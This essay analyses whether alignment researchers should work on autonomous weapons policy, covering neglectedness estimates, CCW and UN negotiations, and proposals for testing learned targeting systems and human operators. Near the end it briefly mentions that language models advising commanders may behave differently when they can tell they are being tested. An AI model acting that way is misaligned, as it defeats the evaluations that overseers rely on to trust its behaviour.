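The two issues in the example are also very close. The smaller issue is ahead by a factor of 1.5, or about a third of a point in the 80,000 Hours scoring system. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. If the square-root curve applied instead of the logarithmic one, the larger issue would be ahead by a factor of 2.6.

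Neglectedness also depends on whether we count current workers or all the work ever done. Cotton-Barratt's curve uses the total, but the 80,000 Hours tables use current staff and annual spending. If the smaller issue had 100 workers for 15 years and the larger one recruited its 1,500 in the past year, each would have received 1,500 person-years of work, and the larger issue would be ten times as good a choice. Current headcount is often good enough for comparing fields that have grown at similar rates. It could mislead people about a long-running negotiation, where some of the old work still helps and some is out of date.

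### Thresholds and deadlines

Some work achieves nothing until it is complete. A treaty that falls one vote short may have no legal effect, so the last person to join the campaign could matter as much as the first. Suppose a treaty needs 1,600 person-years of work and people will put in 1,500 without any newcomers. Another 100 person-years would secure the treaty, while any smaller addition would be wasted.

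Nobody knows the requirement that precisely, and the uncertainty makes a large difference. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that mentions policy change as a possible case, gives a formula for it. If the work required could be anything between x and y, with equal chances for each doubling in between, then raising the total effort from z₀ to z₁ increases the chance of success by

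ln(z₁ ÷ z₀) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

If the treaty needs somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years of work, the same extra 100 person-years raise the chance of success by about 9 percentage points. If it needs somewhere between 100 and 10,000, they raise it by only 1.4 points. In both cases the gain from one more person is proportional to 1 ÷ effort, so the logarithmic rule still applies. A threshold is therefore a good reason to join a crowded campaign only if people know roughly where it is.

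Diplomats may know this quite well just before a vote, because they can ask governments how they plan to vote. They may also know how much routine work a treaty requires, such as briefing every delegation. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt noted that a predictable minimum like this breaks the logarithmic pattern, since nothing can succeed until somebody has done that work. But a threshold can also be out of reach. Any member of the CCW can block a decision, so no number of extra campaigners will help if one government won't change its mind.

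Deadlines also change the calculation. Research that nobody does this year will often get done later, so Cotton-Barratt warns against crediting a researcher with the full value of a result that would have come anyway. But if a decision is about to become permanent, work done later will come too late to inform it. Suppose an issue will receive 20,000 person-years of work over two decades, but governments will settle the rules after the first 400. A person-year before the decision adds one part in 400 instead of one part in 20,000, so it is worth 50 times as much as the eventual size of the field suggests.

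A deadline can also be too short for a newcomer to help. A machine-learning researcher who needed a year to learn the laws of war could have done little for the Pentagon's policy update, which was due within 90 days. The experts drafting an instrument for the CCW have two years, so the same person could learn the subject and still contribute.

### Missing skills and wasted effort

The headcount treats all workers as interchangeable, which is wrong for a subject that needs both lawyers and engineers. Someone from 80,000 Hours, commenting on the forum essay *Against neglectedness*, suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by talent. A field with plenty of one and little of the other gains much more from adding the scarce one.

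We can use the same formula for two kinds of worker. Suppose the 1,500 people on the larger issue in the invented example are 1,485 lawyers, diplomats and campaigners and only 15 engineers. Their effective effort is √(1,485 × 15), or about 149. One more engineer raises it by 3.3%, and one more campaigner by 0.03%. With an importance of 10, the engineer adds 0.32 and the campaigner 0.0034. An extra person on the smaller issue adds 0.010, so the engineer should join the larger issue even though it is crowded, and the campaigner should choose the smaller one.

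The square root gives engineers as a group as much weight as everyone else combined, which is generous. But if we cut their weight from a half to a tenth, the next engineer still adds about 0.065. The result could be wrong if the field has few engineers because it has little for them to do. If the remaining disputes about autonomous weapons are over what governments will sign, more technical advice may not help.

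Existing workers may also be doing the wrong things. *Against neglectedness* reports that of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most urgent problem in the area. If only 500 of the 1,500 people on our larger issue were doing anything useful, an extra useful person would add 10 ÷ 500 = 0.020, twice as much as on the smaller issue. But the newcomer has to be better than the average person already working on it. Cotton-Barratt makes this exception for climate change, which he would recommend to someone with a much better way of making progress than the typical work in the field.

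Some of the existing effort may cancel out. Climate campaigners work both for and against nuclear power, and all of them make the problem look less neglected. Subtracting opponents from supporters overstates what an extra supporter adds, because opponents can respond. If 800 people worked for a weapons treaty and 700 against it, subtraction would leave 100, and an extra supporter would seem to add 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. But if every new supporter prompted the opponents to recruit someone too, the newcomer would achieve nothing. The alignment community could create this problem on its own, since its members disagree about a ban. Ten people who agree with Aguirre and ten who agree with Bogosian would add 20 to the headcount but might not bring either result any closer.

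### Issues that are too neglected

A newcomer to an empty field has to work without teachers, data or contacts. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes finding animal welfare issues that apparently nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Starting on a new issue takes extra work, because somebody first has to learn the basic facts with no earlier research to build on, so the neglect was less of an advantage than it first seemed.

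Political movements may also become more effective as they grow. In *Neglectedness is overrated*, a 2025 forum post, Feng argues that each additional protester can make a demonstration more powerful, and that new supporters make a cause harder for policymakers to ignore. He thinks most returns follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, then growing rapidly and finally levelling off. His example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, which still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. If returns follow this curve, a crowded field may be at the stage where additional work achieves the most.

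80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at a very small scale, but thinks there are good theoretical and empirical reasons to expect diminishing returns across whole problem areas. It considers increasing returns more likely inside a single organisation. The protest example doesn't settle whether returns would increase for an alignment researcher, who would probably join as a policy analyst. A campaign that gains from its next 10,000 marchers may have little use for another analyst.

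### Where the issue begins and ends

A person who wants to count the people working on "the issue" has to decide what the issue is. Bondar and Mande's proposal to extend the Pentagon's policy to targeting software belongs to military AI, and perhaps also to autonomous weapons. The testing of learned targeting systems, which pick out targets by patterns they have found in training data, is a much smaller subject. With invented numbers again, the rule gives a different answer for each:

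| Issue | Importance | People | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 30 | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| Autonomous weapons | 10 | 1,500 | 0.0067 |
| Testing learned targeting systems | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

The broad figures are averages, so all three rows would match if the people working on military AI were spread across its parts in proportion to importance. They differ because too few people in this invented field work on testing. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with narrow problems scoring higher, just as malaria looks more urgent than global health in general, but warns that someone can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Both sides of a comparison should therefore be about equally narrow. Comparing testing for targeting systems with the whole of alignment research would be unfair, because alignment research also has parts that hardly anyone works on.

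A worse mistake is to take the importance from one row and the headcount from another. Dividing the importance of military AI by the number of people who test targeting systems gives 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, which is 60 times too high. People can easily make this mistake in ordinary argument when they describe the danger of a war fought by machines and then point out that only a few people work on some technical detail.

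It is also hard to decide who counts as working on a problem. Aguirre's post mentioned only non-governmental organisations, which leaves out diplomats, military lawyers and the engineers who test weapons for arms companies. 80,000 Hours would count people deliberately trying to solve the problem and treat the rest as indirect effort. It then lowers the tractability score, because the indirect workers will already have tried many promising ideas. Either way of counting is acceptable if applied to both issues.

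For a person choosing a job, the best definition of neglectedness is usually the one that fits the job. *Everything is neglected* also advises comparing an issue with the realistic alternatives, because almost any issue gets less than somebody thinks it should. An alignment researcher who would spend the next two years designing tests should compare that with spending them on alignment research.

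### Criticisms of the criterion

*Against neglectedness* objects that the formula reduces to "good done per extra person", since everything else cancels. It adds that if nobody works on a problem, calculating the percentage increase from adding one person means dividing by zero. It also finds it strange to avoid a problem because others are spending money on it, since an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry just because it had received a large investment. 80,000 Hours had listed the American government's spending of about $8 billion a year among its arguments against working on climate change.

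80,000 Hours doesn't deny that the terms cancel, but it splits the calculation up because people find the whole too hard to estimate in one step. When nobody seems to be working on a problem, 80,000 Hours assumes at least $1 million of existing effort unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, which avoids dividing by zero. The comparison with entrepreneurs is weaker than it looks, because they can profit by taking customers from a rival, whereas a charity that takes over another charity's work has achieved nothing new.

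The essay's best argument is that a few people do much more than the rest, often for reasons that don't carry over from one subject to another. It therefore proposes comparing pairs of a person and a problem instead of problems alone. The commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can change a result by up to a factor of 100. This largely concedes the point, because 80,000 Hours wants a gap that large before it trusts a ranking of problems, so a good match between person and problem could reverse many rankings. In a later comment, 80,000 Hours said that a related set of criticisms probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change but did not change their order.

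*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't guarantee that a neglected cause is the better choice. Returns may fall in two fields, but if one started much higher, its thousandth worker may still achieve more than the other's tenth. The framework correctly counts such differences under importance and tractability, so nobody should dismiss an issue merely for being crowded. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the framework's equation, so "it's not neglected" is often a general impression rather than the result of a calculation.

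The factors can also depend on one another. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a box that is equally likely to contain a puzzle worth $1,000 that is almost impossible to solve or a trivial one worth $1. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) values an attempt at $250, but an attempt is worth less than $1 because the valuable puzzle is almost impossible to solve. Weapons treaties may be similar. A treaty that bound the United States, Russia and China would be very important but very hard to get, while one among willing states would be easier to get but less important. Anyone who multiplies the importance of the first by the tractability of the second will greatly overestimate the value of a campaign.

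80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. Governments might neglect a treaty because the likely victims are foreigners who can't vote, and then an extra advocate could do a lot of good. They might also neglect it because their diplomats have looked for wording that rivals would accept and found none.

### The facts needed for autonomous weapons

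An alignment researcher who accepts the logarithmic rule should move to weapons policy if

I_w × f_w ÷ R_w > I_a × f_a ÷ R_a

The letters w and a stand for weapons policy and alignment. For each problem, I is its importance, adjusted for tractability, R is the effort it already receives, and f is how much this person would achieve compared with a typical worker in that field.

Estimating R for weapons policy requires counting the people who work on the rules, including those in governments, and finding out how many of them oppose each other. Estimating f is easier if we know which skills the field lacks and whether alignment researchers have them or could learn them before the next decision. Only work finished in time can affect the CCW's draft, however large the field becomes afterwards. If another qualified engineer would otherwise fill a position, a researcher who takes it adds much less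 than the formula suggests.

The value of the alternative may matter most. Someone who thinks advanced AI is 100 times as important as autonomous weapons, and equally tractable, would favor weapons policy only if that field were less than a hundredth the size of the alignment field. If the two fields were the same size, this person would have to be 100 times as effective in weapons policy as in alignment, which is the most that 80,000 Hours allows for personal fit. The precedent argument could change these numbers, because 80,000 Hours would ideally count a problem's effect on other problems as part of its importance. If solving the weapons problem also solved 1% of the advanced AI problem, autonomous weapons would be twice as important by this person's estimate, and the weapons field could be up to a fiftieth the size of the alignment field.

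## How crowded autonomous weapons policy already is

When Aguirre called autonomous weapons neglected in 2020, he counted only non-governmental organisations, although governments had already been discussing the weapons in Geneva for six years. Governments have done much more since then, and the UN General Assembly has taken up the subject every year since 2023. This work has produced a good deal of agreed text but no binding rules, so a newcomer needs to know what is blocking such rules as well as how many people work on the issue.

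### Who works on the issue

Governments do their drafting in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to all 128 members of the CCW. Each government picks its own delegates, who are mostly diplomats and lawyers, with some officers and engineers. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted Lex International, a Geneva group, as saying that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the push for treaty negotiations, and that the main opponents included the United States, Russia, India and Israel.

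The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, takes part in the talks and proposes legal wording. The coalition Stop Killer Robots lobbies governments and counts how many are ready to negotiate. It had about 180 member organisations in 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition and has written much of the legal case for a ban. Another member, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), reports on the meetings in detail through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will.

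Two research institutes supply analysis that diplomats use. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, briefs delegations on the technology and possible rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies how governments read the law and what they might accept. The Future of Life Institute has focused on reaching the public and policymakers through open letters and films, and is the main link between these organizations and people who worry about advanced AI.

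Perhaps the equivalent of 110 to 190 full-time people work on autonomous weapons policy, though this is a rough guess based partly on the meeting schedule. The expert group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. If 100 delegations sent two people each, and each person spent four days preparing for every day of meetings, that comes to 10,000 working days a year, or about 45 full-time people. The 180 campaign organisations would add between 18 and 90 if each gave the issue between a tenth and a half of one person's time. The total also allows 50 for the ICRC, the institutes, universities and the Future of Life Institute.

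Most of these inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out military lawyers and weapons testers, who apply rules instead of proposing them. But if the total is roughly right, the field is smaller than its publicity suggests. One more full-time person would increase the effort by 0.5% to 1%, about ten times the increase in the hypothetical example of an issue with 1,500 people.

Money is harder to count, because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the institutes pay for this work out of budgets that mostly cover other work. At $150,000 a person, including travel and offices, 150 people would cost about $22 million a year, and governments would pay a large part of that as diplomats' salaries. The issue has at least one philanthropic funder, Lex International. AFP described it as a funder of policy work, while AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called it an advocacy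 group, so it may do both.

### How one government can stop the talks

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process to 2013, when CCW members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up the formal group. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

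In the talks, the members first give the expert group a mandate, which sets out what it may produce. The group's chair writes a draft from governments' proposals, and delegates argue over it paragraph by paragraph. When the chair thinks a text is ready, he asks whether anyone objects, and the group adopts it only if no government does. The members then decide by the same rule what to do with the group's report. A single government can therefore block the mandate, the report, or any action on the report.

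A delegation can also hold back its objections until late in the talks. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) recorded the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could accept a paragraph in March and reopen it in September. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded large last-minute changes to text that the group had worked on for three years.

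Governments have reason to block a new CCW protocol even though it would bind only the states that joined it. A treaty can make a weapon disreputable everywhere. It can also help create customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Türkiye was worried enough about this to state for the record that the experts' text did not show what customary law already required.

The consensus rule had already stopped the treaty's supporters at the previous Review Conference, in 2021. Stern reported that the issue went back to the experts because of resistance from Russia, the United States and others. The Swiss delegation, speaking for Germany as well, complained that some countries had misused the rule to block changes. Stop Killer Robots called the conference a dead end and suggested that willing states reach an agreement elsewhere and then put pressure on the rest.

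Many governments still prefer the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. Japan, India and South Korea made this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Africa wanted to negotiate a treaty but warned against moving the talks outside the convention. So campaigners who took the issue elsewhere would lose some of the governments that agree with them, at least at first.

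Some meetings involve little work. The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, delegates skipped the general debate, adopted their report and set the dates for 2026.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. The report characterises autonomous weapons and affirms that the laws of war apply to them. It requires control and human judgement so that armies can comply with those laws. It also lists ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life and includes a section on accountability.

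The clearest advance is the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, because governments had failed to agree on one for over a decade. The December draft characterised such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator had set the target's parameters. According to a UN transcript, the chair said on the last day of the talks that the group understood the final version to depend on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

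He also distinguished two kinds of instruction. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the definition apparently doesn't cover that weapon. It does cover a weapon that is given only a category of target and finds specific targets itself. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by this test, and Aegis in its automatic mode seems to be one too. Scharre and Horowitz's objection to broad definitions has less force here, because they were worried about a ban, and the experts' text prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons and regulates the others.

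Governments agree less where they would have to give something up. Austria said the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how soldiers should exercise judgement and control, and Switzerland regretted losing elements it considered central. In a paper written for the last session, the ICRC (2026) had asked governments to keep the prohibitions in the draft and eventually to add one on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, as opposed to a house that soldiers happen to be using. In November it was still asking for the prohibition on targeting people, which is close to what Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute want most.

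Some governments also qualified their consent. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that "must" referred only to obligations a state already had, and that references to control and judgement did not require constant human control of a weapon. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Russia also welcomed the report but said it had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions. Since both Austria and Russia could accept the text, it probably did not narrow their main disagreement.

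Still, the report means later negotiators will not have to spend their first years arguing over what an autonomous weapon is, unless someone reopens the question, which the consensus rule allows.

### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the CCW's members met in November. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). During a single week of talks in March 2026, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined the call (WILPF, 2026). By August, these states included 66 of the CCW's 128 members (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026), which is just over half, enough to win an ordinary vote but far short of consensus.

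Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations, but got only the experts' two-year drafting mandate. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. Activists quoted by AP blamed the United States too.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. In 2023 the members asked only for "elements" of an instrument, and they now want the instrument itself, with a recommendation on whether it should be binding. But the experts need consensus to make that recommendation, so Russia or Türkiye could prevent them from recommending a treaty. The outcome is closer to what the United States requested than to what the seven countries wanted. In September the American delegation asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting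 time and subgroups on specific legal and technical issues.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in 2023 for governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He leaves office at the end of that year without one. According to Anews, his disarmament chief, Nakamitsu, was also disappointed that disputes over procedure had stopped the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out existing rules, even though wars were killing more civilians.

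Governments that want a treaty have other routes. Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. That conference might well keep the custom of deciding by consensus, though. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

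### What the General Assembly's votes show

No single government can block a General Assembly resolution, but resolutions on weapons don't bind anyone. Drafts on weapons go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly. The figures below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024), and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

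| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report collecting the views of governments and others |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Talks in New York open to every UN member |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | That the CCW finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation" |

In October 2026, 163 states on the committee went further and called for negotiations on an instrument. The number in favour has hardly changed, although the request is now more demanding. Changes of a few votes mean little. In 2024, the committee's count was 161, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The count rose to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada also voted in favour, according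 to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The governments that didn't support the resolution matter more than those that did. In 2023 Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against it in committee, and China, Israel, Türkiye, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Several of these countries make or buy military drones on a large scale. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but by December 2025 it had joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a related resolution on AI in the military. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

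On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. It got only 118 votes, with 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine states with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so they may have objected to other wording, such as a reference to the total elimination of those weapons. Even so, an alignment researcher who prefers to work on nuclear command is unlikely to find the diplomacy easier.

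About 84% of UN members now want negotiations on autonomous weapons. Campaigners have few governments left to persuade, and those have heard the arguments for years and rejected them. Someone organising support in a country that already votes yes would be joining a very crowded part of the field.

### American, Russian and Chinese policy

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't rule out weapons that choose their own targets. Senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before fielding, and check whether they have been tested under realistic conditions. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, such as Aegis, are exempt from this review. The deputy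 defence secretary can also waive the review if the armed forces urgently need a weapon. An update to the directive, ordered in June 2026, was due in September.

The United States can rewrite its directive without asking 127 other governments, so it can improve or weaken the directive much faster than states can change a treaty. In Geneva, the American delegation praised the experts' report and suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. The United States has long preferred non-binding commitments. In 2023 it published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

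Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers weapons that use AI. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control should take, and it thinks autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the laws of war. It also insists that the only proper place to discuss these weapons is the CCW, where Russia can block any decision.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it. In September 2026, it supported the further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable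 to everyone, but didn't say whether the rules should be binding.

India's delegation asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Bogosian made a similar complaint about Western campaigns, but here it came from a government that abstained or voted no while most Western governments voted yes. His worry that only democracies would come under pressure looks less serious now that the American government openly opposes a treaty and faces few consequences for it.

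### Whether the choice is between a treaty and nothing

Before the Review Conference, SIPRI researcher Blanchard argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that people had made the deadlock worse by treating a treaty as the only success worth having, which he called a "ban or bust" mentality. He and a colleague had found that policymakers were weighing many options. These options varied in how restrictive they were, whether they covered human rights and international security as well as harm in war, and whether they took the form of treaties, political commitments or continuing dialogue.

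Policymakers also disagreed about pace. Some feared that a modest result would use up the chance for a serious one, while others saw any agreed text, even a statement on how existing law applies, as a step towards stronger rules. Little of this appears in public statements in Geneva, because speaking time is short and governments keep their internal debates confidential. Blanchard thought states might therefore agree on more than they realised. He admitted that a longer list of options could instead make it harder to settle on one. He wanted governments to be more open about their positions so that they could find out which was true.

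The September transcript partly supports him. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate, then offered to work on another mandate if others objected. The experts' report is itself an agreement without a treaty. The November decision, which left the instrument's legal status for later, is the kind of step his incrementalists favour.

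But he underrates how much depends on the few governments that object. Under the consensus rule, finding that 100 states agree doesn't help much. Türkiye rejects even a step towards a binding treaty, and Russia sees no need for additional restrictions, so a wider choice of instruments doesn't obviously bring either of them closer to agreement. Austria, by contrast, complained that another round of discussion would not settle anything the experts had already failed to settle. If governments get used to extending the talks, they can end up with a series of small steps instead of a result, while armies keep buying the weapons.

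Blanchard's argument is more useful for choosing what to work on. Someone who thinks only a treaty counts will consider the whole effort a failure unless Russia agrees to one. Accepting smaller results also makes it worth working on the Pentagon's directive, common tests for a group of allies, or guidance for the officials who review new weapons. None of these needs the consent of every CCW member, and all of them would change how some army behaves, though they would do less than a treaty to slow a race between rivals.

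### What the field lacks

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre also called the issue relatively tractable, "at least for now". His claim that it is neglected has held up better. One or two hundred specialists is still a small number given the issue's possible importance, though the issue does have a campaign, and a larger one than hypersonic missiles, which Bogosian suggested as a comparison. Six more years of work produced a definition and a new mandate, but the governments whose consent matters most still refuse to be bound.

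Political will in those few governments is therefore the scarcest resource and the hardest for an outsider to supply. More money would pay for more campaigners, but the campaign has already persuaded most of the governments that campaigners can persuade. Further campaigning might achieve more in Washington or Delhi than in Geneva. Diplomats are also short of time. Panama said in September that it would want no more than five days of meetings a year if the members merely repeated the old mandate, because the disarmament calendar was already so full.

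The case that the field lacks technical expertise is stronger than it was in 2020, because the open questions have become more specific. France's list of subjects that the experts had not resolved included how to test and evaluate the weapons, when a modified system needs a new legal review, and how far a system may change the limits of its own mission. The United States also named reviews of modified systems as unfinished. If a weapon learns after its review, a lawyer needs help from someone who understands the training to say how much retraining makes it a different weapon. But governments could hire that help, so the shortage may also exist because some of them have little interest in an answer.

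Access to the weapons is probably scarcer than expertise. Outsiders rarely see how an army tests an autonomous weapon or what data its developers used. Türkiye stated that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A researcher without security clearance or a partner in the armed forces could write a good testing standard but couldn't check whether any weapon met it.

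## What alignment researchers could add, and what they would give up

Alignment researchers who can't see secret weapons can still help write the tests that an army runs on them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, proposed that researchers from many countries help set the standards and that each government use its own staff to check its own weapons, so no government would have to reveal how its weapons work. This suits researchers who don't want to campaign for a treaty or ignore the weapons. They would contribute only where they know something that diplomats, lawyers and officers don't.

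### The call for AI researchers

In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained that autonomous weapons got little attention compared with superintelligent AI, even though the danger from the weapons depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They also feared that, because civilian and military AI are so similar, governments might censor papers and restrict researchers' travel to keep an advantage. They advised against restricting chips or software to stop the weapons from spreading, because they thought it would be futile. They asked governments to publish detailed reports on what the weapons can do and how armies use them.

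Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, made a more specific request in their 2025 paper. They want AI researchers involved from the first draft of a rule until after the weapon is in service. Defence officials wrote the early rules with little help from scientists, and armies have since said they lack people who understand AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to human soldiers. They want governments to agree on when a civilian data centre or AI researcher becomes a lawful military target. They would rather have testing standards set by a voluntary group of states, which can revise its rules, than by a fixed treaty.

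Some of this may not appeal to alignment researchers, because many want governments to restrict the most dangerous AI research and may not see more openness as a benefit. The paper also recommends that universities and companies keep civilian and military staff apart, which is hard to reconcile with asking civilian researchers to work with armies. Advising on a public standard is probably compatible with both, but helping to build a particular weapon is not.

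### Testing weapons in unfamiliar conditions

A learned targeting system can fail when conditions change in a way that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system trained on images of many landscapes but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the system more closely to Europe, so it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included them.

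An average score can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose testers show a system 10,000 vehicles, 9,500 of them in forest and 500 in desert, and it identifies 99% of the forest vehicles but only 79% of the desert ones. Its overall score is 98%. An army that relied on this score and used the system in a desert would see about ten times as many mistakes as it expected.

A better test would report each condition separately and include some conditions that the developers had never used for training or adjustment. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. To show this separately for ten kinds of terrain, they need about 30,000. Few armies would stage that many, so most would have to be simulations, and somebody would have to show that the simulations resembled a battlefield.

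Testers would also have to decide when to test a system again. The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "substantial" for a retrained model. The amount of new data is a poor guide, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal after a little retraining or hardly at all after a lot. A rule could instead require a full review whenever the old and new versions give different outputs on more than, say, 1% of test cases. The testers would have to keep those cases secret so that developers couldn't train the model to pass them.

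Alignment researchers understand these problems, but so do engineers who work on self-driving cars. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, is one of the largest specialisms in alignment, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues think performance in realistic conditions should count for more. Alignment researchers probably have a clearer advantage with language models that advise commanders than with software that only recognises trucks, because language models can give wrong advice persuasively and may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

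### Whether the person approving has control

In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues worried, like the LessWrong commenter Ben, that the "human in the loop" might only press a button, and they thought the phrase was becoming meaningless. In the 2025 paper they add that people often accept bad recommendations from a machine, especially when they are in a hurry or unsure they have the authority to refuse. They cite two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues in which people trusted AI too much when deciding whether to kill.

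An army could test for this by putting deliberate mistakes into an exercise. Suppose the system proposes 100 targets, ten of which are wrong. An operator who approves everything makes the right decision 90% of the time but catches none of the mistakes. An operator who rejects eight of the wrong targets and nine of the valid ones makes the right decision 89% of the time but has far more control. The testers could then cut the time for each decision from two minutes to ten seconds and see how many mistakes the operator still catches.

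They would also need to check what the operator can see. A careful operator who sees only the picture that misled the machine may make the same mistake. A treaty that required operators to pass a test like this would be harder to evade than one that required only a human in the loop, although an army could still choose its best operators for the test and put less careful ones in the field.

Of the tasks that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, this is the closest to alignment research, which includes work on how people can supervise AI systems that are faster or more knowledgeable than they are. Results from weapons operators might also apply to advanced AI, so a researcher who worked on this would not be giving up alignment entirely. But psychologists have spent decades studying pilots who rely too much on their instruments, and could design much of the test without alignment researchers.

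### A definition for machine learning

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose new rules for any military system that meets two conditions. It must depend on machine learning in a way that creates special risks, such as unpredictable escalation or failure in unfamiliar surroundings. The machine learning must also contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves them. They call these systems AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons and describe them as a subset of lethal autonomous weapons. That isn't quite right, because their examples include Project Maven and other software that doesn't attack anything itself. The definition covers a different set of systems from the text that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026:

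| System | Geneva text | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The Harpy, which finds radars by simple rules | Covered | Not covered |
| A drone with a neural network that finds and attacks trucks by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | Not covered | Covered |

Their definition is a sensible way to decide what to test, because software can propose the wrong target no matter who approves the attack. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because it would cover a lot of software that no major army will give up. It also applies only if machine learning is "necessary" for the system to work, so a manufacturer could avoid a ban by claiming that it wasn't. Officials would need an engineer to judge that claim.

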